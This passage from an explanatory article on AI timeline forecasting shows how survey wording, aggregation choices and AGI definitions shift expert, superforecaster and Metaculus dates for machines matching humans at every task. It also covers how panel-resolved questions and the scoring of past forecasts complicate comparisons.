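- Some may have answered when employers would actually replace people, although both questions told them to consider only whether it was feasible.

At least one later publication makes the last of these mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question explicitly excluded deployment. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and researchers then checked it.

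An apparently even smaller difference in wording also changed the answers about when machines would do every task. Half of the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half received numbers of years and supplied the probabilities. Both are ways of describing the same belief. The table shows the median raw answers that Adamczewski reports.

| Chance that machines can do every task | When respondents supplied the years | When respondents supplied the probability |
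|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |

Respondents who named the year when AI would have a given chance of reaching a milestone predicted a wait half as long as those who gave the probability for a given year. The combined forecasts show the same pattern, at 17 years compared with 34, as do forecasts for particular jobs. Respondents asked for the probability that machines could do a retail salesperson's work by 2043 typically said 50%, but about 85% of those asked for the year when the probability would reach 50% chose 2043 or earlier.

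Perhaps people take the numbers they are shown as a hint about what answer is reasonable. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts weights them equally. Its headline date therefore averages two different answers to the same question, and a survey that used only one version could easily report a date a decade earlier or later.

### One set of answers, several curves

AI Impacts also has to choose how to combine the answers. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers to get a probability for every year, then takes the mean across people for each year. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these choices affect the results.

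The first step, fitting a curve to each person's three answers, distorts some answers badly but matters little overall. AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, which can match only two of the three answers exactly. One respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98% on the fitted curve. Using curves flexible enough to match all three answers hardly changed the combined forecast.

The choice between the mean and the median matters much more. If five researchers give chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% that machines will do everything by 2040, the mean is about 32% and the median is 5%, because two confident people raise the mean. If their chances for 2100 are 20%, 90%, 95%, 99% and 100%, the mean is 81% and the median is 95%, because one doubter lowers the mean. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, as Adamczewski found for every milestone he examined.

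For his preferred summary, he takes the median and combines the questions about tasks and occupations. The rows show when each curve reaches a given probability.

| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's 50% date for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116. His new summary uses the same answers but moves the headline date from 2047 to 2073. Most of the public discussion had used only 2047. He is moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement but has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, so 2073 is not a correction of 2047. He would rather people quoted two points on the curve than a single year.

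Other ways of averaging fail on these data. Taking the mean of the years gives absurd results like the 784,000 years above. Another method averages the odds in a way that gives more weight to extreme forecasts. It turns forecasts of 1% and 10% into about 3.2%, and 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%, whereas the ordinary mean is just over 5% in both cases. But so many respondents were practically certain one way or the other that this method gives 0% or 100% for nearly every year.

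The researchers also disagree more than a single curve can show. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. On occupations, the answers for 2080 and 2100 fall into two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so few researchers hold a view close to the average. They may not know how divided they are, since only 10% of those Grace and colleagues asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would match people at every task.

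### General AI according to different groups

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists when AGI would arrive. The institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the institute's article instead defines the milestone as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

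Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave 2050 as its arrival date and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Both groups gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true, so their dates would be later without it. The overall probability of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall median would be around 2057.

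Metaculus defines general AI with lists of tests rather than a general description. Its question about "weak" general AI requires one system that can hold a convincing conversation, pass tests of language and school mathematics, and play an old video game. The stricter question requires a system that can pass a longer and harder conversation test, show broad knowledge on exams, write programs and assemble a model car. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus's forecasts have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even for the version that includes robotics.

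| Group | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines are better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI meets the standard for non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | One system passes a list of tests | About 2030 |

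Metaculus's users give by far the earliest date, but passing a fixed list of tests is easier than outperforming professionals in every office job, so they and LEAP's experts could both be right. A system that could do almost any office job might also fail Metaculus's stricter test, which includes building a model car, because nobody had it attempt that task.

Definitions don't fully explain the difference in dates. LEAP's standard leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet than the AI researchers' "every task". LEAP's experts also answered more than a year after the AI researchers, following rapid progress, but still gave a later date. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people with similar training often disagree widely about timing, even when they look at the same data.

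On this question, the superforecasters on LEAP expect the milestone only three years sooner than the experts, a small difference compared with the effect of changing a question's wording. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the superforecasters expected slower progress than the AI experts on all four AI results scored so far.

### When panellists settle their own question

LEAP's dates may be late partly because the question resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. The panellists therefore had to forecast one another's future opinions as well as the technology. Someone who believes that AI will meet the standard in 2035 could reasonably answer 2045 if they expect most of their colleagues to take another ten years to accept that it has.

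Researchers using the same definition of AGI can disagree about whether it already exists or is even possible. In an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 3.9% thought it impossible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

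Another 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. If they all conclude that AGI exists by the time they predicted, 66% of the group will say so by late 2031. A majority vote of these researchers would then resolve the question about two decades before the date LEAP's experts expect. The sample is small and the definition is looser than LEAP's, so the two surveys don't contradict each other. But they suggest that who is on the panel could affect the official date as much as anything an AI company does.

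Panellists who vote on whether AGI has arrived can recognise an obvious success that a fixed list of tests would miss, and can refuse to count a system that passes the tests by some trick. But their standards may rise as AI improves, and the panel's membership may change over the decades. Those who predicted a late date may also be slow to admit that AGI has arrived, particularly if they earn more for accurate forecasts. The 2022 tournament's question about Bostrom was an extreme version of this problem, since it depended on one person's opinion.

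### Has any crowd done better on dates?

Very few of these forecasts can be scored yet. The combined forecast from the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of machines that do everything by 2027, the survey's first date for them. If 2027 passes without such machines, that will be little evidence for or against the forecast, since many much more sceptical people would also have given a 90% chance of nothing happening.

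LEAP's question about when AI will reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours will probably resolve sooner. If it happens in 2027, the superforecasters, whose median was 2028, will be closest, and the public will be off by ten years. But an early arrival always favours whoever gave the earliest date, so that result alone would be weak evidence of who knows more about AI.

A small team of specialists made some of the more accurate forecasts in *AI 2027*. Todd writes that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in that scenario, which would make it one of the most accurate forecasts he considered. It even underestimated revenue, forecasting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. This is weak evidence for small expert teams in general, because people remember the scenario partly for how well it has done, and the team itself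 produced the 70% to 90% figure.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 also provide no evidence that crowds forecast better than experts. AI Impacts did not ask laypeople or superforecasters for a date. LEAP asked laypeople, superforecasters and experts for probabilities, and all three groups gave similar answers that were too low. No published comparison yet shows that a crowd's average forecast for the date of an AI milestone was more accurate than the experts' average.
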